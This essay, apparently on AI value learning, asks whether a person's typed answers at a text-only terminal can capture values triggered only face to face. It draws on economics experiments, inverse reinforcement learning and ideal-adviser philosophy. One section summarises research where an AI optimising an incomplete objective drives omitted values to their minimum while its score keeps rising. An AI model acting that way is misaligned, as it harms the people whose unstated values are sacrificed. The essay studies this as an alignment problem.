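The Swiss survey lacked real consequences, as do many of the written questions a designer might ask. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2022) tested whether this changes how patiently people choose. They offered people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, such as €10 today or €12 in a month, and randomly selected who would receive real money.

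In a working paper on two of the experiments, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2020) report that students in Seville chose to wait in an average of 5.6 of ten choices between money today and money next month, whether the money was real or imaginary. In northern Nigeria, where interviewers visited 721 households, the average was about 2.5 in both cases. With UK data added, for a total of 2,038 participants, the researchers could rule out a difference between real and imaginary money of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people differ from one another.

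This is a clear success for unpaid answers, but it only compares them with paid answers to the same question, and both could be poor guides to what someone does with a credit card. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, gave tests of patience to 181 online workers. The answers were reasonably stable and had about the usual associations with behaviour, but they predicted individual people's behaviour poorly. Both findings can hold because a weak correlation is easy to detect in a large enough study but improves individual predictions very little. If a test has a correlation of 0.2 with some behaviour, using it reduces the typical error in predicting a person's score by only about 2%, since √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98.

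In the working paper, Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn against extending their result to risk or to choices that affect others. The evidence is less encouraging for what people say they would pay for something, such as the protection of a wetland. They tend to state more than they pay when the money is real, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. In a meta-analysis of such comparisons, Murphy and colleagues (2005) found that the typical overstatement was modest but some were enormous. Hainmueller and colleagues also note that these amounts are unreliable, and compare this to their own difficulty with rejection rates.

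A plausible explanation for the difference is that imaginary money affects the two kinds of choice differently. When someone chooses between €10 today and €12 in a month, both options are equally imaginary. When someone offers €50 for a wetland, the offer costs them nothing, but they still get to feel generous. Similarly, accepting an applicant for citizenship in a survey is courteous, but no one becomes a citizen as a result. If this is right, a designer should be most suspicious of questions in which one answer is admirable but has drawbacks for the respondent only in real life.

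### Generosity in games and at the collecting bucket

Economists often use games with real money to study how people treat others. In the dictator game, one participant receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. Economists usually interpret a gift as a sign of altruism, but people who give money away in a laboratory may not be generous elsewhere.

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises six doubts that Steven Levitt and John List (2007) raised about whether behaviour in laboratory games predicts conduct outside the laboratory. Experimenters watch the participants, and the participants' choices are unlikely to be truly anonymous. Context affects those choices, and experimenters can't fully control it. The stakes differ from those in real life, the participants differ from the people who usually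 make such decisions, and the game limits what they can do and how long they have to do it.

Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that most experiments are meant to test general principles rather than to predict behaviour in a particular place. A charity appeal in one town is also a special situation, and may predict behaviour in the next town no better than a laboratory experiment does. He also argued that when researchers had deliberately matched a laboratory task to a situation outside, there was little evidence that the results failed to hold there.

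A critic of terminal proposals can accept nearly all of this. Camerer's strongest claim is about laboratories that researchers set up to resemble a real setting, while the designer of a closed room removes as much as possible. A terminal proposal also has to capture a particular person's values, so finding general principles of human behaviour isn't enough.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether behaviour in an unfurnished laboratory predicts behaviour outside it. They had 363 people in London play seven games involving gifts, trust and cooperation. On a later day, as each person left the laboratory, an assistant outside asked them to carry boxes, lend him a phone, or donate to one of two charities or to the laboratory's own research, depending on the day. Only one of 48 correlations between the games and these situations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three that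 chance alone would produce. The published version (2019) also concludes that the games explain behaviour outside the laboratory poorly.

About two-thirds of the correlations between participants' decisions in different games were significant, so many of them seem to have played consistently, but how they played revealed little about whether they would carry a box. The evidence against the games is weaker than the count suggests, however, because each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation between games and behaviour outside them was 0.14 in other research.

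In line with Camerer's argument, Wang and Navarro-Martinez then designed four versions of the dictator game, each closer to a real charity appeal than the last, and had students in Barcelona play one or two of them. A few days later, the students received €15 in notes and coins for taking part. As they crossed a square on campus soon afterwards, a woman with a bucket asked them to donate to a similar charity. They didn't know she was part of the study.

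| What the student did in the laboratory | Correlation with the donation in the square |
|---|---|
| Shared €5 from the experimenter with another student | 0.21 |
| Shared €5 from the experimenter with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Earned €5 by typing, then shared it with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Earned €4.90 by typing, then met a collector at the door | 0.65 |

The largest improvement came when the students had to earn the money. In the third version, they still made their decision at a computer, with no collector present. Meeting the collector raised the correlation by only 0.07, which could have been due to chance. This is some of the best evidence against the third premise, because it suggests that people at a screen can behave much as they would in front of a person asking for money. But the money was real and already theirs, so this wasn't a text-only setting as defined here.

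The 0.65 may also overstate how well the method predicts conduct. Students who played the last version had met a woman with a bucket a few days earlier, and some may have wanted to act consistently. Students who hadn't played gave about the same on average in the square, but individual players could still have been repeating their earlier choices.

A few weeks later, the students received an email about volunteering. Making the game more like the charity appeal did not make it better at predicting who would show interest. So Wang and Navarro-Martinez had found a good way to measure how a student responds to a collector, which is narrower than generosity. A designer who wanted to measure someone's kindness this way would need a separate game for each kind of occasion.

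Gregory Mitchell (2012) compared laboratory and field results on a much wider range of psychological topics. Large laboratory effects were more likely than small ones to reappear outside. Results from the psychology of work carried over best, possibly because work involves defined tasks that researchers can copy, whereas behaviour between strangers depends on details that researchers don't know they have left out. Effects from social psychology changed sign more often than those from other fields. For example, something that made people more helpful in the laboratory might make them less helpful outside. This weakens the case for a terminal, because many of the habits at issue in the objection concern how people treat one another.

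### Asking people about their lives

Two large studies found that asking people questions was generally more informative than watching them act, even though text may leave out what triggers their decisions. Frey and colleagues (2017) measured the same people's willingness to take risks with both questionnaires and tasks in which they made risky choices for money. The questionnaire answers agreed better with one another and changed less over several months than their choices in the tasks did. Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) compared questionnaires and tasks that measure self-control. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes such as drinking and smoking, while the tasks barely predicted them.

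A task shows what someone did on one afternoon. A person who answers a question about how often they lend money to friends can draw on years of lending in many different moods and places. The benefit of drawing on so many occasions can be large. Suppose that someone's behaviour on any occasion has a correlation *ρ* with their behaviour on any other. The average of *n* occasions then has a correlation of

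*ρ*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

with a new one. If *ρ* is 0.2, a single occasion predicts the next with a correlation of 0.2, but the average of 25 occasions predicts it with a correlation of about 0.42. The same average predicts the average of another 25 occasions with a correlation of 0.86. So a written summary can carry a great deal of information from outside the room, even though the person writes it inside.

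This is a serious problem for the objection. The man who takes the smallest piece at dinner can probably remember that he does it, and report it if asked, even when he isn't at the table. The fourth premise, that nobody can recover from the record what the setting fails to trigger, therefore looks doubtful for any habit the person has noticed.

The formula assumes that he averages his past accurately, but people may selectively remember the dinners that fit their picture of themselves. Eisenberg and colleagues also relied on participants' own reports of their drinking and smoking, so someone who thought too well of himself could have given matching answers to the questionnaires and the questions about those habits. That would make the questionnaires look better at predicting behaviour than they are.

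Written answers also depend on someone thinking of the right questions. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez gave their participants a questionnaire about how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as helping a stranger carry parcels. The participants didn't have to think of these deeds because the psychologists who wrote the questionnaire had listed them. A question about taking the smallest piece of food would probably work as well, but neither a man who has never thought about this habit nor a designer who has never seen him eat will raise it.

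### Averages and individuals

Written answers can predict a group's average behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about most of the people in it. In the following made-up example, three people type how much they would give to a collector and later meet one.

| | Typed amounts | Amounts given | Average typed | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | €0, €5, €10 | €10, €5, €0 | €5 | €5 |
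| Second group | €6, €12, €18 | €2, €4, €6 | €12 | €4 |

In the first group, the average promise equals the average donation, but the person who promised the most gave nothing. In the second group, the average promise is three times the average donation, but each person gave a third of what they promised, so anyone who knew this could predict every donation. A designer with only one person at a terminal can't tell which group that person belongs to.

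Many of the successful predictions above were of averages. The Swiss ballots were secret, so nobody knows whether any particular respondent voted as they answered. Brañas-Garza and colleagues put different people in the paid and unpaid groups, so they couldn't compare one person's choices in both. A language model that predicts the average answers to a survey has the same limitation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez did follow individuals, but even a high correlation shows only that people who give more than others in one place tend to give more than others in another. Ranking people by generosity doesn't show how much a donation matters to someone compared with their own lunch, which a utility function also has to represent.

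A terminal has one advantage over these studies. A survey can ask each person only a few questions, while a designer could ask the person in the room thousands, or ask a simulated person many more. Asking that many questions would average out lapses of attention and passing moods, but not an error that the room causes every time, such as a willingness to spend money that isn't real.

### Where written answers carry over

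Written answers have the best chance of matching conduct when people also make the real decision by reading about it. Many modern decisions are like this, such as voting on a stranger's application, choosing a pension or signing a petition. For these, a person's answers at a text-only terminal may be close to a representative sample of their real decisions. The person also has to be attentive, and it helps if making the choice hypothetical takes the same thing away from both options, as it does with €10 today and €12 in a month.

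People's reports of their past face-to-face decisions are probably more trustworthy than their predictions about face-to-face situations they have never been in. The women who imagined a harassing job interview were predicting how they would react, whereas a woman who had sat through several could have written that she smiled and answered, and why. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of answer directly, but the success of questionnaires about people's own lives makes the difference plausible.

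Reports of this kind work only if someone asks about the right occasions, and they are weakest for people with little experience to report. Someone who has never been poor or seriously ill has no such occasions to average, so they have to rely on prediction when asked how much relieving poverty or illness should count in a utility function.

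## What can be inferred from choices made in one setting

Researchers could measure the gap between written answers and conduct because they had observed both. A designer who has only a typed record can't make this comparison. The objection's fourth premise is that nobody can use such a record to work out what the setting fails to trigger. Simple arithmetic is enough to test this premise for a person's choices, as opposed to what they report about themselves.

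### Three men who type the same thing

Suppose a man has €50 and someone asks him for part of it. His utility is *m* if he refuses and *m* + *bp* if he gives, where *m* is the number of euros he keeps and *p* is 1 if the person asking is in front of him and 0 otherwise. The bonus *bp* depends on giving because a bonus he received either way would not affect his choice. Refusing leaves him with a utility of 50, and giving €10 leaves him with 40 + *bp*. He gives whenever *bp* is greater than the amount requested.

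In a text-only setting, *p* is always 0, so he refuses every request whatever the value of *b*.

| Value of *b* | Any typed request | €10, face to face | €30, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 15 | Refuses | Gives | Refuses |
| 50 | Refuses | Gives | Gives |

More typed requests don't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two values of *b* after seeing a record *D* are

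P(*b* = 15 | *D*) / P(*b* = 0 | *D*) = [P(*D* | *b* = 15) / P(*D* | *b* = 0)] × [P(*b* = 15) / P(*b* = 0)]

The record is equally probable under every value of *b*, so the fraction in the first brackets is 1, and the odds after 10,000 requests are the same as before he typed anything.

A preference for simple models breaks the tie in favour of *b* = 0, because a program without the bonus is shorter. Simplicity is often a good reason to drop a term. If a weather model tested in every phase of the moon predicts equally well without that term, the moon probably doesn't matter. But *p*, the presence of another person, never changed while the man was typing, so his record is no evidence that it doesn't matter to him.

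A more cautious designer could keep all three values and weight them by their probabilities. If each has a probability of one third, the average *b* is about 21.7, and an AI acting for the man would agree to give €10 face to face but not €30. This compromise is reasonable, but it comes entirely from the designer's starting probabilities.

The example also assumes that text has no effect. If a vivid description had half the effect of a real person, *p* would be 0.5 at the terminal. The man would then give €10 there if *b* were 50, since the bonus would be 25, but not if *b* were 15. The designer could detect even a weak response to text if the requests were small enough, but would still learn only the product *bp*. A bonus of 25 could come from *b* = 50 and *p* = 0.5 or from *b* = 25 and *p* = 1. To find *b*, the designer would have to know how much weaker the man's response is to text than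 to a real person, which they can't learn from text alone.

### Fewer frames, more rankings

The formula assumes that the man has a single utility function. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a way to judge what is better for someone without that assumption. It describes a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is a frame, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. A frame may affect what the person chooses, but a planner doesn't count it as part of what the person gets.

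Option *x* ranks above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any frame considered. If *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options that the person would be willing to choose, and *G* is the set of situations considered, the rule is

Option *x* ranks above option *y* if and only if *y* is never chosen in any of the situations under consideration where both are available.

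Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular, so a planner who followed them couldn't lose points the way Lichtenstein and Slovic's student could. The drawback is that many options remain unranked.

If we treat the other person's presence as a frame, the man with *b* = 15 chooses in two frames, at the terminal and face to face. When someone asks for €30, he keeps his money in both, so keeping it ranks above giving it. When someone asks for €10, he keeps the money at the terminal but gives it face to face, so neither option ranks above the other. If the designer drops the face-to-face frame, keeping the €10 ranks above giving it, even though nothing about the man has changed.

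Dropping frames can add rankings but can't remove any, because "never chooses *y*" is easier to satisfy when there are fewer situations to check. Bernheim and Rangel point out that "all behavior is coherent within a sufficiently narrow scope", since a single choice has nothing to conflict with. A typed record can still contain conflicts, as it would with the safer bet and the long shot. But it can't show conflicts between choices made at the terminal and choices made elsewhere, so it makes people look at least as consistent as they are, and often more so.

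Adding frames can also make choices harder to interpret. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if one considered every conceivable situation, a person's choices might conflict so often that they would be nearly useless as a guide. They therefore allow a planner to exclude some choices, preferably on evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, which does not show that they wanted to be hit.

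A defender of the terminal could exclude face-to-face choices on these grounds only by showing that people misunderstand their options when someone is in front of them. Sometimes they do, for example when a participant wrongly trusts a calm experimenter. But the people in Cambridge who felt a sample shock probably understood the choice better than those who only read about the shock.

Asking the person which of their choices should count doesn't provide a neutral answer. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who chooses one thing in advance and another on the spot. Any decision about which choice to trust would also have to be made in advance, so it wouldn't be impartial between the two. Similarly, a person's decision to trust their typed choices isn't impartial if they make that decision by typing.

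It is debatable whether the other person's presence is a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the decision instead. A red car would still be red, so its colour is part of the option. If an AI handled the man's money, the person asking would still be standing in front of him, which suggests that their presence is part of the option too. But he would no longer have to refuse aloud, so the embarrassment of refusing looks more like a frame.

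If a person's presence is part of the option, giving to someone in the room is a different option from giving to someone on a screen. The typed record contains no choices of the first kind, and a designer might notice that gap. If presence is instead a way of framing the same option, the record seems to cover the right options, so the designer has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

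### More rooms rather than more questions

Computer scientists study a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity from the kind that matters. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, like counting in cents instead of euros, never changes a choice, and neither does adding the same amount to each reward. The ambiguity that matters arises when two goals lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour elsewhere.

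An agent in a maze might always take the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y*, though less, and pass through *y* when that adds no steps. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, then it values *y*, and the distances indicate how much.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can find the rewards of *d* states to within *ε* using at most a constant times log(*d*/*ε*) environments. Rewards are scaled so that the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter finds the best state with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between many pairs of states at once, and finds the worst in the same way. In each further environment, the agent chooses, for every remaining state, between staying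 there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state, and the experimenter adjusts the odds for the next one. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, this takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to narrow down the other rewards, or 27 in total.

The same halving would work on the man. If *b* lies between 0 and 50, someone could ask him in person for €25, then for €12.50 or €37.50 depending on his answer, and so on. Five of these requests would narrow *b* to a range about €1.60 wide. Typed requests would not narrow it at all, even if he received 10,000 of them.

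Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. The best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried had an error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately. After 25 mazes chosen to be as informative as possible, this error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random.

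The single-maze methods favoured the goals with few rewards among those that fit, much as a preference for simplicity favours *b* = 0. When Amin and Singh made this preference too strong, the result implied that the agent valued nothing.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour places no constraint on the rewards for events the agent could never reach from where it starts. For someone in a closed room, a face-to-face request is such an event. If a learner infers a goal from an agent's behaviour in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable states, the goal is not guaranteed to be right. It will depend mostly on the learner's own bias towards some explanations over others.

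Inference from one setting to another can fail even when the same events are possible in both. Suppose a man donates through a website, and half of his donations bring a thank-you note. His donations show only what donating is worth to him on average, say 10. It might be worth 10 with or without a note, or 20 with a note and 0 without. If an AI arranges donations that never bring a note, it can't tell whether they are worth 10 to him or nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that can depend on what follows an action. Asking him to compare a thanked donation with an unthanked one would resolve the ambiguity, so asking for comparisons at a terminal can sometimes reveal more than watching what people choose to do.

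Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. Within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, so the researchers suggest observing several environments. A designer would probably learn more by adding a second room than by asking a new type of question in the first. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly notes that when a human and an AI act together in only one environment, some ambiguity about the human's goal remains, even if the human can actively work to resolve the AI's uncertainty.

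Ambiguity does no harm if every goal that fits the data leads to the same actions. An AI would refuse typed requests under all three values of *b*. The man's typed record may therefore be good enough for an AI that answers letters on his behalf, but not for one that runs his household.

These results assume that the agent pursues one fixed goal, either perfectly or with errors of a known kind. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely behave this way. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two suitably different environments can determine an agent's goal if the agent behaves exactly as the theory assumes. It also shows that a goal under which the agent's behaviour is only close to optimal in both environments can lead to very bad choices in a third.

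The man's *b* might also vary from place to place. If he refuses €20 to a stranger in the street but gives €20 to a cousin at dinner, no single value of *b* fits both choices. A designer would have to observe him outside the closed room to discover that the formula is wrong.

### What happens to a value left out

Wrongly setting *b* to 0 would do the man little harm if an AI only made occasional suggestions, but more is at risk when an AI pursues the resulting utility function as far as it can. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives an AI a function that includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but all the attributes compete for limited resources, so the world can contain only so much of them. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

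The first result is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its function.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system as an example. The designer cares equally about four attributes, whose squares can sum to at most 100, but the system's function includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The table uses made-up starting values and a minimum of 0.

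| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | System's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer would be pleased at first, because true utility rises from 16 to 20. True utility then falls below 16 while the system's score keeps improving, so a short trial could be misleading.

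Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the damage has no limit when, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, any change becomes either impossible or undesirable if pushed far enough. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Under this condition, fully optimising any function that omits an attribute will push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

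That proviso matters for the objection. If an AI ignored a man's habit of taking the smallest piece at dinner, he would lose something, but the loss would be limited. If the function omitted his concern for the people around him altogether, the outcome could be much worse. The assumption about resources also matters, since some values may take no resources to preserve, or may improve along with the values in the function. The theorem is a good reason to worry about omissions, but it doesn't show that every omission leads to disaster.

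In the model, a person can avoid the damage by changing the AI's function along the way to include the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the most good. At the start of the table, those attributes are advertising revenue and engagement quality, so the system's function is good for the moment. By the second row, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and the person should stop the system. This works only if the person can see how the world is changing and the AI moves slowly enough for them to react. Someone in a closed room who types a single final function can't see those changes or react to them.

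Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider requiring the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. This is difficult because the AI would have to protect things nobody has told it about.

### Missing from the record or missing from the model

The fourth premise is about what somebody can recover from a record. A model of the person may still include things the record lacks, depending on how the designer builds it.

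A behavioural model is the most exposed, because what it would do face to face depends on its builder's assumptions. Those assumptions needn't be arbitrary, since a builder who knows how other people behave could start from a typical value of *b*, though that value may be wrong for the man at the terminal. What he types may also contain clues about *b*, a possibility the example rules out by making *b* independent of everything else about him. In Barcelona, the amount students shared with a charity at a computer predicted fairly well what they later gave a collector, at least when they had earned the money first. So the premise is too strong if it means that a record never carries information about behaviour in other settings.

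Christiano's 2012 construction uses the simplest program that fits the record, and it is harder to predict whether that program would include the man's response to people in front of him. Suppose that removing this response would shorten the program by 20 bits. A standard way to favour simplicity halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the version without the response by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. But the response may come from the same memories and habits that shape what he types. Removing it could then take extra instructions, and if they added 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of keeping it.

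Nobody knows what the shortest program for a person looks like. A program that only prints "no" can reproduce a record of 10,000 refusals, but a long and varied record seems more likely to require modelling most of the person, since a man's letters to his sister draw on the same history as his behaviour at her table.

Christiano feared in 2011 that the simplest program would describe the whole universe. Such a program would include how the man responds to people in front of him, along with the rest of his life. But the designer needs to disconnect him from his room and give him new text to read, and the program may have no separate part that does what he does. The new text might have no effect, because the simulated universe already contains the text he originally read.

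In Christiano's other exotic case, a powerful agent that simulates the man might also change what the man encounters and so control what he types. Christiano thought different measures of simplicity might solve some of these problems, but he saw no easy general solution.

An accurate emulation of the man doesn't depend on the record, so it has his value of *b* even if nobody has ever seen him give anything away. If it met a convincing simulated stranger in a simulated street, it would give or refuse just as he would.

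The emulation doesn't reveal what the man values, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to a complete account of his behaviour. At a screen, where *p* is 0, the emulation refuses every request, as the man does. For *b* to affect the utility function, somebody would have to build the street, or the emulated man would have to write down what he would do there.

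## Whether reflection can supply what the setting leaves out

A man who refuses every typed request for money could also type that he usually gives something to people who ask him in the street. He only has to remember doing so. Any designer can give this reply if they treat the person at the terminal as someone working out what is worth wanting, rather than just someone to be observed. The reply relies on four claims.

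1. The deliberator can find out how they respond in everyday situations, by remembering or by reading what others have written.
2. They can judge from this information which responses matter, and how much.
3. Their judgement stays sound during a long time alone.
4. Where they remain unsure, they can write a procedure that will find the answer later.

The reply can succeed even if one of its claims is weak. For example, a deliberator with a poor memory could still write a good procedure for recovering what he forgot, though he would need sound judgement to see that he had to write one.

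### What people know about their own choices

Even if the man who takes the smallest piece at dinner has never noticed the habit, his sister may have, and she can still write to him about it in a text-only setting. The habit stays hidden only if neither he nor anyone he hears from has noticed it.

A person who knows that he takes the smallest piece at dinner also needs to know why, or he can't say what an AI should protect in situations unlike dinner. He might do it out of fairness, to look polite, or because he is never very hungry. An AI that served the first motive would make sure everyone got enough to eat, while an AI that served the second would make sure other people saw him being polite.

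People can be badly wrong about their reasons. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases. In the other cases, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

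Wu found the same effect with text. Fifty people read pairs of AI-written answers online and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer labeled as the one they had chosen. People detected 18 of these 200 swaps. One participant, asked to compare answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose one about the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

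These participants were judging unfamiliar faces or text and had little reason to suspect a trick. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the time. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of the reasons they gave fitted their original answer. So the 91% figure for undetected swaps probably overstates how often people had lost track of what they preferred. People would surely notice if their own notes reversed their feelings about a close relative.

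Still, a deliberator can't tell whether a reason is his real one by how convincing it seems. Wu also cites evidence that the effects of a false choice can last. People went on to prefer a face they had wrongly been told they chose, and people whose political answers were reversed shifted how they intended to vote. This could matter in the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), where each day's user relies on notes he doesn't remember writing. If a slip in the notes reversed a close judgement, he might defend the reversed version and pass it on. Comparing the notes of many copies of him would catch a random slip, but not a false explanation that all the copies tend to give.

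### Advisers who read about lives and advisers who live them

Knowing his own responses doesn't tell the man how much each one should count. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in "ideal adviser" theories, which define what is good for someone as what a better-informed version of them would recommend. The forum writer crazy88 and a co-author illustrate the reason for such theories with a man who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, and who wouldn't want to if he knew the facts. But a fully informed man also wouldn't want to look up cinema times, because he would already know them. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed man would want his actual, less informed self to want.

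The requirement is demanding because the adviser, as Norlin (1995) describes them, fully comprehends, in imagination as well as intellect, the ways the person's life could go. According to Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, one attraction of such theories is that a person's good depends on something in that person, which helps explain why they would care about it.

A person deliberating at a terminal is a modest version of this adviser. He has more time and information than other people, and he tells an AI what to provide for those who still live outside the room.

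Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. On the *report model*, the adviser learns about possible lives from accurate descriptions, which Sobel thinks isn't enough because only someone who has experienced certain lives can judge them. On the *experience model*, the adviser lives those lives, but living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has lived in fifty cities can move to a remote village, but can't find out what it is like to live there having known nowhere else.

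To avoid this, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad.

| How the adviser learns about a life | Sobel's objection | Closest equivalent at a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an accurate report | Some lives can't be judged without experiencing them | A deliberator who reads letters and memoirs |
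| Lives many lives in turn and remembers them | Earlier lives change how later ones feel | A deliberator who looks back on his own past |
| Forgets each life before the next, then remembers all of them | Remembering differs from living, and may cause madness | A chain of users who forget each day and have only notes |

The last row is an imperfect match. QACI's users never recover their memories, so they avoid the shock that worried Sobel, but each learns about the earlier days only from a report.

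Several replies accept that the adviser will make mistakes. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that much of Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs. No computer program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet people can easily see that some will. Similarly, an adviser may judge many lives well without being able to judge all of them. Gwern adds that a demand for perfection would rule out any moral system, which suggests that the argument proves too much. The philosopher Stephen Campbell made the related point that people can compare ice cream flavours well enough without ranking them perfectly.

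Anton Tupa, whose thesis Gwern also discusses, challenged Sobel's starting point. He argued that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, and doubted that knowing what something is like has much to do with evaluating it. This is plausible for deciding whether something is good or bad, since people can know that torture is bad without being tortured. But a utility function also has to weigh one bad thing against another, and a comfortable reader who is told that thirst is unpleasant can still misjudge how bad it is.

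crazy88 and the co-author offer a more practical defence. Ideal adviser theories try to say what a person's good *is*, so they have to be right in every case. A designer only wants to find out what people value, to a reasonable level of accuracy. The distinction is sound, but it gives less protection to a terminal proposal, where an AI may sacrifice whatever the deliberator leaves out.

Sobel had two further objections. Informed versions of the same person at different times may disagree, and choosing one as the authority seems arbitrary. An adviser used to an extraordinary existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair at the prospect of living with severe brain damage.

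To settle disagreements, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of the person who had developed along different paths from different starting times, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. They would not need amnesia, though none would have experienced every life. If most possible paths led to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. The authors also concede that the parliament might still vote that ordinary people are better off dead.

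For terminal proposals, the usefulness of a parliament depends on what its members have experienced. If some had spent years raising children and others had nursed the sick, they could correct one another. If the members were a thousand copies of the man who had all sat in the same room, they would be more likely to agree, but they could easily all overlook the same thing.

### Whether the adviser is still the same person

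Connie Rosati (1995) objected that a person might have no reason to follow the ideal adviser's advice. How people appreciate things depends partly on their own traits. A timid woman and a bold one will experience the same mountain differently, and an adviser who could fully appreciate both their lives would have to be able to set both temperaments aside. Rosati worried that an adviser without any such limitations would no longer have a personality from which to advise anyone. Sobel similarly thought that the limits these theories remove help shape people's ability to value anything.

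Rosati also doubted that such theories can handle questions about what kind of person to be, because people can hold ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals are among their motives. If the timid woman wants to become braver, an adviser can take that wish into account. According to Gwern, Beaulieu also argued that an adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate different viewpoints, and that people should welcome changes in what they want that come from learning more.

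That last point seems right if learning causes the change. If the timid woman reads that the path is safe and then wants to walk it, she has no reason to reject her new wish. But if she stops caring about mountains because she hasn't seen one for two centuries, her old self would have good reason to doubt the new one's advice. Someone at a terminal might have trouble telling these changes apart, since both would feel like seeing things more clearly.

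### Judging an experience before having it

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people face a version of Sobel's problem in ordinary life. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some also change what people care about. Having a child, Paul's main example, can do both.

To decide by expected value whether to have a child, someone without children would need to know how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. They can estimate the probabilities, but Paul argues that they can't put a value on being a parent, because they don't know what it would be like for them. They could do so after having a child, but by then the child may have changed their preferences. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may help someone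 decide whether to have a child, but someone writing a utility function has to decide how much parenthood matters without finding out what it is like.

The obvious remedy is to ask parents. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this kind of advice on a smaller scale. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women who knew only the other woman's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The same was true in a second experiment, in which people predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Participants still expected information about the event itself to be more useful.

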